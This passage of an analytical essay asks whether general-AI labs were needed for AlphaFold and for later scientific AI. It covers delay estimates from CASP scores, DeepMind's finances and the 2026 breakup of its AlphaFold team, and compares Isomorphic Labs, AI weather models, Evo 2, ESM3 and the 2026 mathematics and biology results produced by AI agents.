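Still, defenders of general-AI labs can point out that no funder had done it for protein structure, and can argue that an AI lab had a motive that biologists and drug companies lacked. Moult told Randolph that DeepMind chose the problem because it offered a clean test of whether the company had succeeded. A firm that wants to show how powerful its learning methods are has a good reason to enter someone else's contest. A company that wanted to sell machine learning would have had just as strong a motive as one that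 wanted to build general AI, but DeepMind was the company that acted on it.

AlQuraishi also saw a drawback to DeepMind's speed. If the same work had taken ten years instead of four, he thought, several laboratories would have published more of the ideas along the way, and some of those ideas might have helped with other problems. He still preferred to have AlphaFold 2, but these benefits of a slower route mean that a delay would have been a little less harmful than its length suggests.

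### A rich laboratory that chose simulation

D. E. Shaw Research is a useful comparison because it had long-term private money and a single scientific focus. The hedge-fund founder David Shaw set it up, and it built supercomputers specifically to simulate molecules. To watch a protein fold, its researchers repeatedly calculated the forces on the protein's atoms and updated the atoms' positions in tiny time steps.

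The simulations worked only for small proteins. Bouatta and colleagues put the practical limit at 10 to 80 residues, even with specialised hardware. AlphaFold 2 predicted a chain of 2,180 residues at the 2020 contest, with some manual help from the team. *Starting at Go* says that by about 2010 researchers were already turning from pure physics to statistical methods based on evolution, because simulation looked unlikely to reach atomic accuracy without a revolution in computing.

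So money, patience and a focus on proteins were not enough to produce AlphaFold. The laboratory had committed itself to a method that couldn't yet handle most proteins, whereas DeepMind's team was free to drop physical approaches when they disappointed. This gives some support to the view that a lab with broad interests in machine learning had an advantage over a specialist.

The comparison is limited because D. E. Shaw Research had a different goal. It wanted to know how proteins move and fold, which AlphaFold doesn't explain and which AlQuraishi considers a much harder problem, so it is wrong to say the laboratory failed at AlphaFold's task. The laboratory lacked a bet on deep learning, which Xu made at a small academic institute, so its history doesn't show that it needed an interest in general AI.

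### An illustrative estimate of the delay

The contest scores allow a rough estimate of how long other groups would have taken, but it is only an illustration because it fits straight lines to very few points.

AlphaFold raised the best median score in free modelling from about 40 in 2016 to 58.9 in 2018, a gain of about 18.9 points. AlQuraishi estimated that this was about 1.8 times the average gain per contest between 2012 and 2016, which puts the older pace at about 10.5 points per contest (18.9 ÷ 1.8). At that pace, the 47 points between 40 and AlphaFold 2's score of 87 would have taken about 4.5 contests (47 ÷ 10.5), or about nine years. The field would then have reached 87 around 2025, five years after AlphaFold 2 did.

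The faster trend starts from AlphaFold's 58.9 in 2018, adds 18.9 points per contest, and reaches 87 after about 1.5 contests, in 2021, a delay of one year. But this assumes that another group would have matched AlphaFold's score in 2018. AlQuraishi found that the runner-up had improved by almost exactly as much as the older trend predicted for one contest, which would put it at about 50. From there, even the faster trend doesn't reach 87 until 2022.

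| Assumption | Gain per contest | Year the score reaches 87 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older trend, if the 2012 winner scored 30 | 5 | 2035 | 15 years |
| Older trend, from AlQuraishi's comparison | 10.5 | 2025 | 5 years |
| Faster trend, starting from the estimated runner-up in 2018 | 18.9 | 2022 | 2 years |
| Faster trend, starting from AlphaFold in 2018 | 18.9 | 2021 | 1 year |

The top row shows how much the answer depends on the assumed pace. A pace of 10.5 points implies that the 2012 winner scored about 19, no better than a random model, so the true pace was probably slower. AlQuraishi also used average scores, while the figures here are medians. If the 2012 winner had scored 30, the older trend would have been 5 points per contest and the delay 15 years.

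The short delays are open to doubt too, because the faster trend's rate comes from AlphaFold's own result in 2018. Academic groups had made a gain of about that size once, from 2014 to 2016, but would have needed two more in a row. AlQuraishi warned that progress might stall without new ideas, because laboratories were not measuring structures at an increasing rate.

On the other hand, the longest delay would require deep learning to have had no lasting effect on the pace of progress, which is hard to believe. Xu had already shown that it worked, transformers were spreading throughout machine learning, and academics were developing several of AlphaFold 2's ingredients. DeepMind's arrival gave academics methods to copy after 2018, but it also made some of them wonder whether to leave the field, and more might have stayed without it.

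This evidence seems most consistent with a delay of roughly three to eight years. The lower end allows for a university group combining the available ideas soon after 2020, and the upper end fits AlQuraishi's expectation of the late 2020s. Such a delay would have been a serious loss for biologists who used the predictions in those years, though far from the permanent loss suggested in some versions of the rejoinder.

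### DeepMind under the three kinds of ban

These estimates are for a world in which nobody at DeepMind worked on proteins. A tool-only regime would have caused the full delay only if it had stopped the company from doing that work. In the test below, each set of rules takes effect at the start of 2014, when DeepMind already had a team and a program that could play Atari games.

A ban on superintelligence alone would almost certainly have changed nothing, since DeepMind could still have legally pursued human-level AI. Google would have had little reason to fear that regulators might close its new laboratory within a few years, and AlphaFold 2 would very probably still have appeared in 2020.

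Aguirre's rules would have allowed every program DeepMind ran in those years, so they could have slowed the company only by deterring investors or recruits. By 2014 the investor that mattered was Google, a rich company with many uses for better machine learning. Some researchers might have gone elsewhere, so a short delay is possible. The Sanders–Casar bill's permanent ban would have had a similar effect, but its temporary pause could have been more of a problem. If regulators had defined "advanced AI" broadly and taken years to write their rules, DeepMind might have had to wait for approval to do harmless work.

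A ban on pursuing general AI is the hard case, because AlphaFold's appearance would then depend largely on whether Google still bought DeepMind. There is good reason to think it might have. In 2013 Google bought a three-person start-up founded by the neural-network researcher Geoffrey Hinton, evidently for its people. The start-up had no product and no declared plan to build general AI. AlQuraishi thinks DeepMind's value to Google lay in being "an intellectual core that feeds into other parts of the company", and he compares it with Microsoft's and Facebook's research labs. Those companies had paid for basic AI research without making general AI their declared purpose at the time.

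Google might have paid less for a DeepMind with a narrower mission and been less patient with its losses. But AlphaFold was a small project by the company's standards, and a much smaller DeepMind could have afforded it. The greater risk is that Hassabis would not have sold DeepMind, or that he and his best colleagues would not have stayed, if the law had forbidden the general-AI research they most wanted to do.

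They might also have complied with the ban by changing a few words in their mission statement. The team's slides for the 2018 contest described DeepMind's core mission as being to "develop advanced artificial intelligence and use it to solve important problems" (Evans, Jumper and colleagues, *De novo protein folding using statistical potentials from deep learning*). That sentence doesn't mention general AI, and a company with that mission could have worked on Go and proteins exactly as DeepMind did. A regulator enforcing the ban would have had to look past the mission statement and decide which research served the goal of general AI. AlphaFold would clearly have been allowed. AlphaGo probably would have been too, but the more general MuZero might not.

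The expected delay from this kind of ban therefore depends on two uncertain numbers. If the ban had a 50% chance of keeping DeepMind away from proteins, and the field needed five more years without the company, the expected delay would be two and a half years. A strictly enforced ban that began in 2010 would have caused a longer expected delay, because it could have stopped the founders from raising money and left Google with no company to buy. Even then, people like Jumper, who already wanted to work on proteins, would have used their skills elsewhere.

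## Who builds and maintains specialised scientific AI

Under a tool-only regime, somebody would still have to pay for the next AlphaFold. The argument from capital is that nobody would fund such expensive and uncertain work without the prospect of general AI. DeepMind's accounts can help test this claim because they show how much Google was spending on DeepMind while it built AlphaFold.

### What Google spent

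Google bought DeepMind for £400 million in 2014 (Thomson, 2020, *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount*). The lab's running costs soon exceeded its purchase price. City AM reported in *Google’s DeepMind tripled its multimillion pound spending on artificial intelligence tech talent* that administrative spending, mostly wages, tripled from £54 million in 2015 to £164 million in 2016.

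| Year | Revenue | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | £40.3 million | £126.6 million loss, before tax |
| 2017 | £54.4 million | £302.2 million loss |
| 2018 | £102.8 million | £470.2 million loss |
| 2019 | £265.5 million | £476.6 million loss |
| 2020 | £826 million | £44 million profit |

DeepMind lost almost £1.4 billion from 2016 to 2019, and in 2019 Google waived a £1.1 billion loan to help cover the losses. The loss figures for 2016 come from Business Insider, those for 2017 and 2018 from Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million*, and those for 2019 from Thomson.

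DeepMind made a profit in 2020, but its only paying customers were Alphabet and its subsidiaries, according to TechTalks' *DeepMind becomes profitable—and more enmeshed in Google's business* (2021). Revenue tripled in a year while costs rose by less than a tenth. One source told CNBC that this might be "creative accounting", since Alphabet could pay its own laboratory whatever price it liked. DeepMind did not comment.

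### AlphaFold's share

The reported figures don't separate AlphaFold from DeepMind's other work, so its staff costs can only be roughly estimated. In 2020, DeepMind had about 1,000 employees and spent £467 million on staff, or about £467,000 per employee. At that rate, the AlphaFold team of about 20 would have cost about £9 million a year. Even if the team had been that large from 2016 to 2020, its pay would have totalled less than £50 million, under 2% of the roughly £2.6 billion DeepMind spent in those years.

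Computing probably cost less than salaries. In *How much did it cost to train AlphaFold2?*, the blogger miangoaren estimates that the main training run cost about $200,000, based on the 50,000 processor-hours needed to train OpenFold, a copy of AlphaFold2. Even the upper estimate of $1 million is less than OpenAI spends in a day on running its models, according to Dubach (2026) in *Do Not Disturb My Circles*. These figures exclude failed experiments, but those would have had to cost tens of millions of pounds for computing to cost as much as salaries.

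Many funders outside general-AI labs could have afforded a project of AlphaFold's size. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, spends more than £1 billion a year.

A defender of the labs can object that AlphaFold would cost £50 million only for a funder who already knew which project would succeed. DeepMind was also working on wind power, wildlife in the Serengeti and much else, and most of those projects produced nothing comparable. On this view, the cost of AlphaFold includes a share of the whole laboratory's budget, which also paid for the failures and for the machine-learning researchers who later joined the protein team. This is a fair point about how research works, but a funder who wanted only protein structures would not have needed to pay for projects across the rest of science.

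Google's reasons for paying for DeepMind are harder to establish than the amount. In Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026), Hassabis explains his own decision to sell, saying he chose Google over a higher offer from Meta mainly because Google's computing power would speed up progress towards general AI. He also credits the company with giving AlphaFold "the resources and the time". In return, DeepMind cut energy use in Google's data centres and improved travel times on Google Maps. A company might tolerate large losses to pursue general AI, improve its products or gain prestige, and Google had each of these reasons to some degree.

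In October 2021, a year before ChatGPT, TechTalks warned that Alphabet might push DeepMind towards research that paid off quickly, because it was the laboratory's only source of income.

### The break-up of the AlphaFold team

In late July 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team. Over the previous year, most of the AlphaFold papers' original authors had moved to other work, and nearly a quarter of the full-time DeepMind authors had left the company. DeepMind confirmed the moves. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*, some researchers went to projects based on Gemini, Google's large language model, and others to enzyme design, nuclear fusion and genomics. Others joined Isomorphic Labs.

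Some of the best-known members of the AlphaFold team moved to work outside biology. Early in 2026, Jumper and his AlphaFold colleague Jonas Adler joined "Code Strike", a group Google had formed to make its AI better at programming and catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. When Jumper left for Anthropic, Adler and a third AlphaFold researcher, Alexander Pritzel, decided to join too.

Kohli, the head of DeepMind's science programme, told the Financial Times that for nine years the strategy had been "to focus on grand challenges", with a concrete goal for every project. "The strategy has evolved," he said. DeepMind is now also building Gemini-based systems that assist scientists in many fields and may eventually automate parts of their work. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* likewise presents these systems as an addition to the earlier work. Kohli did not say that DeepMind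 would stop working on single problems, although The Decoder describes the old approach as abandoned.

A DeepMind spokesperson disputed the impression of a sudden change, telling Scientific American that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier. AlphaFold's public database and prediction server remain available (Scientific American, *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*).

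Two academics in the field were unconcerned. Moult called the decision "not surprising", because DeepMind had taken up protein structure to test itself. "They did it," he said. "What's the next mission?" Debora Marks of Harvard Medical School, whose group pioneered methods that AlphaFold built on, said she would have done the same: "Why would you carry on if you were already done?" Moult also doubted that the break-up would slow research, because other groups are extending their own versions of AlphaFold.

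### Did the race pull them away?

One explanation is that competition to build general AI drew people out of narrow science. By the summer of 2026, Google's models had fallen behind its rivals', and Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release dates. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reports that DeepMind engineers blamed the company's neglect of coding. One engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time "because it is a race". Others attributed the departures to aggressive poaching, frustration at being behind, and the hope of getting rich from shares in laboratories that had not yet gone public. It seems Google couldn't compete with such offers, and a protein institute can't easily do so either.

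Google's free cash flow turned negative in mid-2026 for the first time since the company went public in 2004, according to Albergotti (2026) in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*. Hassabis's decision to give AlphaFold away had reportedly caused friction inside the company because it brought prestige but little direct revenue. Hassabis had also spent a year handing Gemini over to Kavukcuoglu. People close to him told Albergotti that he got little satisfaction from being a technology executive.

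Other senior people wanted more room for science than Google gave them. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that chief scientist Jeff Dean left in August to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation, whose charter lets it weigh a public purpose against profit. Dean said that outside a listed company he could make decisions that weren't purely in the company's financial interest. Oriol Vinyals, who helped develop AlphaFold 2's network, went with him. Google has invested in Discovery Loop, so it will still pay for some of their work.

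The other explanation is that the team had finished, and its members were free to try something more powerful. Several known facts fit this better. DeepMind sent people to work on enzymes, fusion and genomics as well as Gemini. If many of them moved before the summer of 2025, they moved before the coding crisis. A system that helps with every kind of research could also be worth more than another specialised model.

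But DeepMind had met only the goal it had set itself. Moult spoke of "a whole string" of related problems that remain unsolved, including how other molecules will bind to a protein as it changes shape. A laboratory devoted to proteins would probably have gone on to those, but DeepMind had wanted a proof and had less reason to stay once it had one.

The explanations make different predictions, so more detailed evidence could separate them:

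- **Dates.** If the work was complete, most people should have moved in the months after May 2024, when DeepMind published AlphaFold 3. If the race drew them away, the moves should cluster around setbacks to Gemini.
- **Destinations.** A count of how many authors went to Gemini, and how many to other scientific problems, would show which kind of work gained most.
- **Choice.** Someone who asks to join a coding team is in a different position from someone whose manager sends them there.
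- **Computing.** DeepMind's internal allocation between science and Gemini would show its priorities more reliably than a job title.
- **New teams.** If DeepMind still starts dedicated groups for single problems and gives them years to work, the old strategy has survived alongside the new one.

On what is known so far, the second explanation accounts well for the end of the team but poorly for Code Strike. Helping Google's models write better software was not the natural next step in biology after AlphaFold, and Jumper and Adler were among the people best able to tackle the problems that remain. The race very probably determined where they went, even if it didn't end the project.

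Tool advocates can argue that a general-AI lab supports narrow science only as long as it suits the larger goal. Hassabis has said he would have liked to make more AlphaFolds first, but even as chief executive he did not get the chance. The lab side can answer that the world lost little when the team broke up, because it already had AlphaFold, with a free database, published methods and many imitators. That is a good answer for AlphaFold, but it doesn't account for the systems the same people might have built next.

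### Isomorphic Labs

Part of the AlphaFold work continues at Isomorphic Labs, a company that has no plan to build general AI. Alphabet created it in 2021 to turn AlphaFold into a business (Bloomberg, *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs Nets $2.1 Billion For AI Drug Design*, 2026), and Hassabis runs it. Its software, IsoDDE, predicts where a drug molecule will attach to a protein and also estimates how tightly it will hold, which helps chemists choose the candidates worth making and testing.

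Investors have been generous, especially this year.

| Date | Amount | Lead investors | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $600 million | Thrive Capital | Alphabet and GV, its venture arm |
| May 2026 | $2.1 billion | Thrive Capital | Alphabet, GV, CapitalG, MGX of Abu Dhabi, Temasek of Singapore, the UK Sovereign AI Fund |
| November 2026 | $5 billion | Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital | Andreessen Horowitz, Alphabet and all existing investors |

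The details of the two later rounds come from the company's own announcements, in which Isomorphic Labs (2026) described the May round and Isomorphic Labs (2026) the November one. The total is $7.7 billion, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). That is more than twice what DeepMind spent from 2016 to 2020, even though Isomorphic told Fortune's readers in May that it needs less computing than a general-AI lab does. (The remark is Hassabis's, in Fortune's *Demis Hassabis on his rush to ‘solve all disease’* (2026).)

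The claim that only general AI can attract long-term investment on this scale is no longer true. Isomorphic had not put a drug into clinical trials when it raised any of these sums, and in November it was still describing preclinical results. Hassabis has pointed out that a new drug takes about ten years on average and that only about one in ten succeeds. The investors who accepted those odds included three state-backed funds, which shows that governments will also invest in specialised AI when offered the chance.

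Drug companies have changed too. AlQuraishi complained in 2018 that they had spent almost nothing on predicting protein structures. Novartis and Eli Lilly are now Isomorphic's partners, and in November MSD agreed to combine its private data with Isomorphic's software to look for cancer drugs (Robinson, 2026, *MSD & Isomorphic Labs Partner on Oncology AI Drug Discovery*).

Still, Isomorphic is a poor test of what would have happened without DeepMind. It began with AlphaFold, staff from DeepMind, a rich parent company and a founder who later won a Nobel Prize. Investors in 2026 are backing a method that has already worked. Nobody offered hundreds of millions of dollars for protein prediction in 2016, and we can't infer from Isomorphic whether anyone would have by 2020.

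### Weather forecasting

Weather forecasting is a better comparison because several organisations worked on the same problem at nearly the same time, and only one of them was a general-AI lab.

Conventional weather forecasting simulates the physics of the atmosphere on supercomputers. AI models instead learn from ERA5, a record of past global weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts reconstructed from decades of observations. A trained network predicts the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead, then uses that prediction to make the next one, until the forecast covers ten days. As with proteins, public institutions supplied the data, and the European centre also produced the conventional forecast used as the benchmark.

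| System | First public | Who paid | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet | February 2022 | Nvidia, with US national laboratories and universities | Close to the European physics forecast for the first few days |
| Pangu-Weather | November 2022 | Huawei | Better than the physics forecast: an error of about 30 metres against 34 |
| GraphCast | December 2022 | Google DeepMind | Better than the physics forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures |
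| AIFS | October 2023, in daily operation from February 2025 | The European centre's member states | Up to 20% better than the physics forecast |

Pangu-Weather's score is its typical error when forecasting, five days ahead, the height at which air pressure falls to half its usual value at sea level. FourCastNet's error on this measure was about 47 metres. The other scores use different sets of measures, so the four systems can't be ranked by these scores. Remi Lam and colleagues at DeepMind compared GraphCast with Pangu-Weather in *Science* in 2023 and found that GraphCast was better on 99% of the 252 measures they could check.

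DeepMind therefore had the best system at the end of 2022, but about seven weeks earlier Huawei had published one that beat the physics forecast. Huawei sells telephones, network equipment and cloud computing. Nvidia sells chips and benefits when anyone finds a new use for them. Neither company needed the promise of general AI to see the value of better forecasts. If DeepMind had never worked on weather, forecasters would probably have lost no more than some accuracy for a year or two.

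Weather researchers and AI labs borrowed methods from each other. FourCastNet and Pangu-Weather adapted versions of the transformer that researchers at Google and Microsoft had developed for images. GraphCast treats the globe as a network of connected points, a design that Ryan Keisler, working alone, had applied to weather in February 2022. Keisler had drawn on DeepMind's earlier research into such networks. The European centre then adopted a similar design for AIFS. A general-AI lab clearly helped this field by supplying a good method, which other people applied, improved and now run every day.

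This looks very different from CASP in 2020, where DeepMind was years ahead. The difference is partly timing, because by 2022 thousands of researchers knew how to train large networks, and AlphaFold 2 had just shown what such networks could do for science. Weather agencies also had many programmers and their own supercomputers, which university biologists mostly lacked. The comparison is good evidence about who can build specialised AI in the 2020s, but only weak evidence about who could in 2016.

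DeepMind's weather research also counts against the simplest account of the AlphaFold break-up, because it shows that the company had not given up on narrow scientific systems. In December 2024, two years into the race with OpenAI, DeepMind published GenCast, which predicts a range of possible weather. It was more accurate than the range of forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on 97% of 1,320 measures.

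### Models of genomes and proteins

AI for biology has had a wider mix of funders since AlphaFold. The Arc Institute, a non-profit laboratory in California, released Evo 2 in February 2025. Evo 2 works like a language model but is trained on DNA, learning to predict the next letter in 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code from across the tree of life. It can also predict whether a mutation is harmful, and was right more than 90% of the time on variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer.

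Private donors fund the Arc Institute, which led the development of Evo 2. The institute's founders include Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe. Nvidia contributed engineers and access to more than 2,000 of its processors. The project did not aim to build general AI, but it drew a good deal on the work of people who do. Evo 2 adapted OpenAI's well-known approach of training a network to predict the next item in a huge body of text and making the network bigger to improve it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, worked on Evo 2 during a sabbatical.

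ESM3, a model that designs proteins, has a history much like AlphaFold's. It began with the protein team at Meta that made ESMFold. Meta closed the team in 2023 while cutting costs, and several of its members founded EvolutionaryScale. They raised $142 million from investors including Amazon and Nvidia, and announced ESM3 in June 2024. One of its designs was a glowing protein that shared only 58% of its sequence with the closest known glowing protein. The company trained ESM3 partly on structures predicted by AlphaFold, so it used a general-AI lab's results as well as its methods.

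In November 2025 the team moved again, to Biohub, a research organisation funded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan. In about two years the research had passed from a technology company to venture capital and then to philanthropy. That doesn't suggest stable funding, and a researcher with a ten-year problem might reasonably have preferred DeepMind in 2016. But it shows that when a large company loses interest in a narrow system, others may be willing to take on the people who made it.

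Evo 2 and ESM3 would both have been well within Aguirre's rules. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters, and by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each letter of training data, it took about 2 × 10^24 operations to train, one five-hundredth of his cap. ESM3 took about half as many.

A tool-only regime would thus not restrict these builders directly, but it could reduce the supply of chips and expertise they rely on. Nvidia can afford to lend processors to biologists because companies racing towards general AI buy so many, and most engineers who can run thousands of them together learned to on language models. The regime would probably make chips cheaper and skilled people easier to hire at first, but later there might be fewer new chips and less new expertise. The balance would depend on how much demand remained from companies building ordinary language models, which most versions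 of the regime would still allow.

Who pays also affects who can use the result. The Arc Institute released Evo 2 for anyone to use, and the European centre did the same with AIFS. Isomorphic, whose investors expect a return, shares IsoDDE only with its partners. Unusually for a company's work, AlphaFold 2 was free to everyone, because Hassabis wanted it to be and Google could afford to agree. A government that wanted to be sure the next such tool would also be free to everyone would have to fund it.

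## Whether the next discoveries need general systems

Funding narrow tools will achieve little if the next discoveries depend on systems that can do many kinds of work. Defenders of general-AI labs can accept that AlphaFold did not need general AI and still argue that its successors will.

In a comment on Matthew Barnett's Effective Altruism Forum essay *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), Guy Raveh suggested speeding up tools like AlphaFold while slowing down language models, since most of AI's scientific advances seemed to have come from the tools. Barnett, who favours faster AI development, replied that he expected AlphaFold to do much less for human health than "general-purpose digital agents" that could replace workers in many jobs.

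His reason is that discovery is only one part of medical progress. Someone also has to develop a treatment, manufacture it and get it to patients. He argues that more money for medical research in 1925 would not have led to widespread MRI scanners, because the scanners needed large plants for liquefying helium, which medical research would not have built. He therefore doubts that better medical AI alone could cure cancer or reverse ageing.

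DeepMind's GNoME, a narrow system that predicts new materials, illustrates his point. It produced 380,000 candidates that should be stable, but chemists still have to make and test the promising ones, as Kohli (2026) acknowledges in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*. But Barnett's example also shows a limit on what digital agents could do, because even if an AI had designed the helium plants, someone would have had to build them. An agent can plan a clinical trial, which AlphaFold can't, but patients still have to take the drug for months before anyone knows whether it works.

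In his essay, Kohli, who works at DeepMind, expects science to move from specialist models to agents that are "more general and capable of open-ended exploration". His example is Google's AI co-scientist, launched in 2025. Several agents built on Gemini read the literature and propose hypotheses and experiments for a goal that people set. Google worked with Imperial College London, Stanford and others to test some of the system's ideas in the laboratory, including new uses for existing drugs, and Kohli calls the results promising. He expects later systems to design experiments and look for the data they need.

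In an interview with Fortune (2026), Jonah Cool of Anthropic called AlphaFold's achievement "incredible" but said his company was doing something different, "working with teams across the scientific process".

### From AlphaProof to general models

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence for this argument, because general models overtook a specialised system within about a year. That system, DeepMind's AlphaProof, proves theorems in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Few people had written proofs in Lean, so DeepMind first used a version of Gemini to translate ordinary problems into it. AlphaProof then attempted millions of these problems, and DeepMind used each proof that passed the check to train it for harder ones.

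AlphaProof learned by the method AlphaZero used to master Go and chess, so it supports the lab side's argument from methods better than AlphaFold does. The proof checker Lean reliably checks each attempt, much as the rules of Go determine who won a game. In 2024 AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, matching the performance of a silver medallist.

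A year later, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems in ordinary language, and an OpenAI model did the same. Kohli says the Gemini model incorporated some findings from AlphaProof. He also says formal systems are at a disadvantage because they have far less human writing to learn from. General models can learn from ordinary mathematical prose, which probably helps explain why they caught up so quickly, though they are more likely to make mistakes that look plausible.

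Olympiad problems have known answers, so those medals didn't show whether AI could do research, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). A group of mathematicians tested this by giving anyone a week to prove ten small results from the group's unpublished papers. OpenAI's model seemed to get five right and DeepMind's Aletheia agent six, though one of the six is disputed, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*.

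### The mathematics of 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometric problem open since 1946. The Decoder reports that human researchers adapted the technique and disproved another major conjecture a week later. In July, one of Anthropic's models resolved the Jacobian conjecture, which dated from 1939 (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI's most famous result concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. OpenAI's agents proved that a flow can break down under a smooth outside force.

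OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others on 1 September. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. About 100 of them first solved a related problem, for fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them that solution to build on. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Checking the proof in Lean took another 17 hours.

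People made several important decisions. They chose the problems, told some groups to look for a proof and others a disproof, and used another AI system to pass the best ideas between groups. The company said the cost was in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

The credit is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on similar problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. He alleges that OpenAI concentrated on the version with an outside force after hearing about their work (Scientific American). OpenAI says that rumours prompted its effort but that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public. The dispute does little to support tool-only development, because Buckmaster and Alpöge also relied on general language models.

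OpenAI's next release showed that it didn't always need a huge group of agents. On 6 October it published 372 results that solved or advanced open problems, almost all of them from one agent and one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the cost of each result at very roughly $100 to $1,000. OpenAI classed 63% of the results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. It had tried about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on about one in eleven.

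On 20 November Alpöge and Anthropic's internal models proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them, and reports that 32 of the top 100 were solved in the six months to early December, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. Only about a fifth of the AI systems' results on the top 300 problems were counterexamples, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

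The publicly available models were weaker. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems on 68 unsolved problems chosen for their interest and difficulty, with a budget of $300 per system per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them. Much of the 2026 record therefore comes from the largest companies' unreleased models, which a tool-only regime is most likely to restrict.

### An argument that doesn't need AlphaFold

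A defender of the labs who cites the Navier–Stokes proof is arguing from what general systems have done themselves. That argument would be just as strong if a university, rather than a general-AI lab, had built AlphaFold, which is a narrow system, or if nobody had built it.

If anything, AlphaFold slightly weakens this argument, since it is the best-known case of AI solving a major scientific problem and it was not a general system. The 2026 results also don't support the causal claim about AlphaFold, because they don't show how soon another group would have predicted protein structures.

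A defender can still make both arguments, but each needs its own evidence. The newer argument is much stronger in mathematics, where a computer can check an answer within hours, than in biology, where someone has to do an experiment.

### The enzyme system that Claude found

In spring 2026 Anthropic set up a biology group to see whether general models could speed up discoveries that begin when a scientist notices something odd in DNA. CRISPR, the basis of modern gene editing, began this way, when scientists noticed an unusual repeated sequence in bacteria. In September Anthropic announced that Claude had found an enzyme system with similar repeats, "with only high-level direction from our scientists" (*Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, 2026).

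Claude agents found an enzyme system called ART in viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 agents went through more than 200,000 sequences, and researchers then tested the finding in the laboratory (Kanchwala, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System*). *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one agent spotted the system's repeats by eye. Nobody had asked about the repeats, and AlphaFold can't make that kind of unprompted observation.

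But a team at the University of Copenhagen had already done unpublished work on the same kind of system and shared it with Claude. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research there, called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding" (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic denies training Claude on users' conversations and says its biologists can't see them (The New York Times, September 2026, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*).

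Whoever deserves the credit, people in Copenhagen reached much the same result without 950 agents, so general AI can't have been necessary for it. General AI may have been faster, since the agents took only 21 hours.

Researchers using narrower tools have made comparable discoveries. One team used an AI search that compares protein structures and found forms of the gene-editing enzyme Cas13 about half the usual size or smaller, according to the Innovative Genomics Institute. Feng Zhang's group at MIT started from one structural feature of the CRISPR protein Cas9 and found a new family of systems that RNA can direct to a target (MIT News). Jennifer Doudna led a team that used a protein-design platform to create a new DNA-cutting enzyme (Fierce Biotech's *Nobel Laureate Jennifer Doudna enters AI protein design arena*).

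### Specialised models in biology

Specialised models are still ahead in protein structure prediction. At the 2024 CASP contest, the leading groups relied mainly on AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3, and improved on them by using better sequence alignments and generating many more trial structures.

The newest specialised systems are also still improving quickly. Isomorphic Labs reported in February 2026 that its drug-design engine, IsoDDE, was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3, released less than two years earlier, on the hardest cases of a small molecule binding to a protein. This is the company's own measurement, relayed by a Chinese news report, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).

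General agents mostly use such models as tools. In the best-documented example, Anthropic asked Claude to design small proteins that would stick tightly to 15 target proteins, a common early step in making a drug (Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026)). Claude received one long prompt and worked for 24 or 48 hours without scientific guidance. It chose where on each target to attach, ran publicly available models to propose shapes and sequences, checked the results with other models that predict how two proteins fit together, and picked the best candidates. Two outside companies made and tested the chosen proteins.

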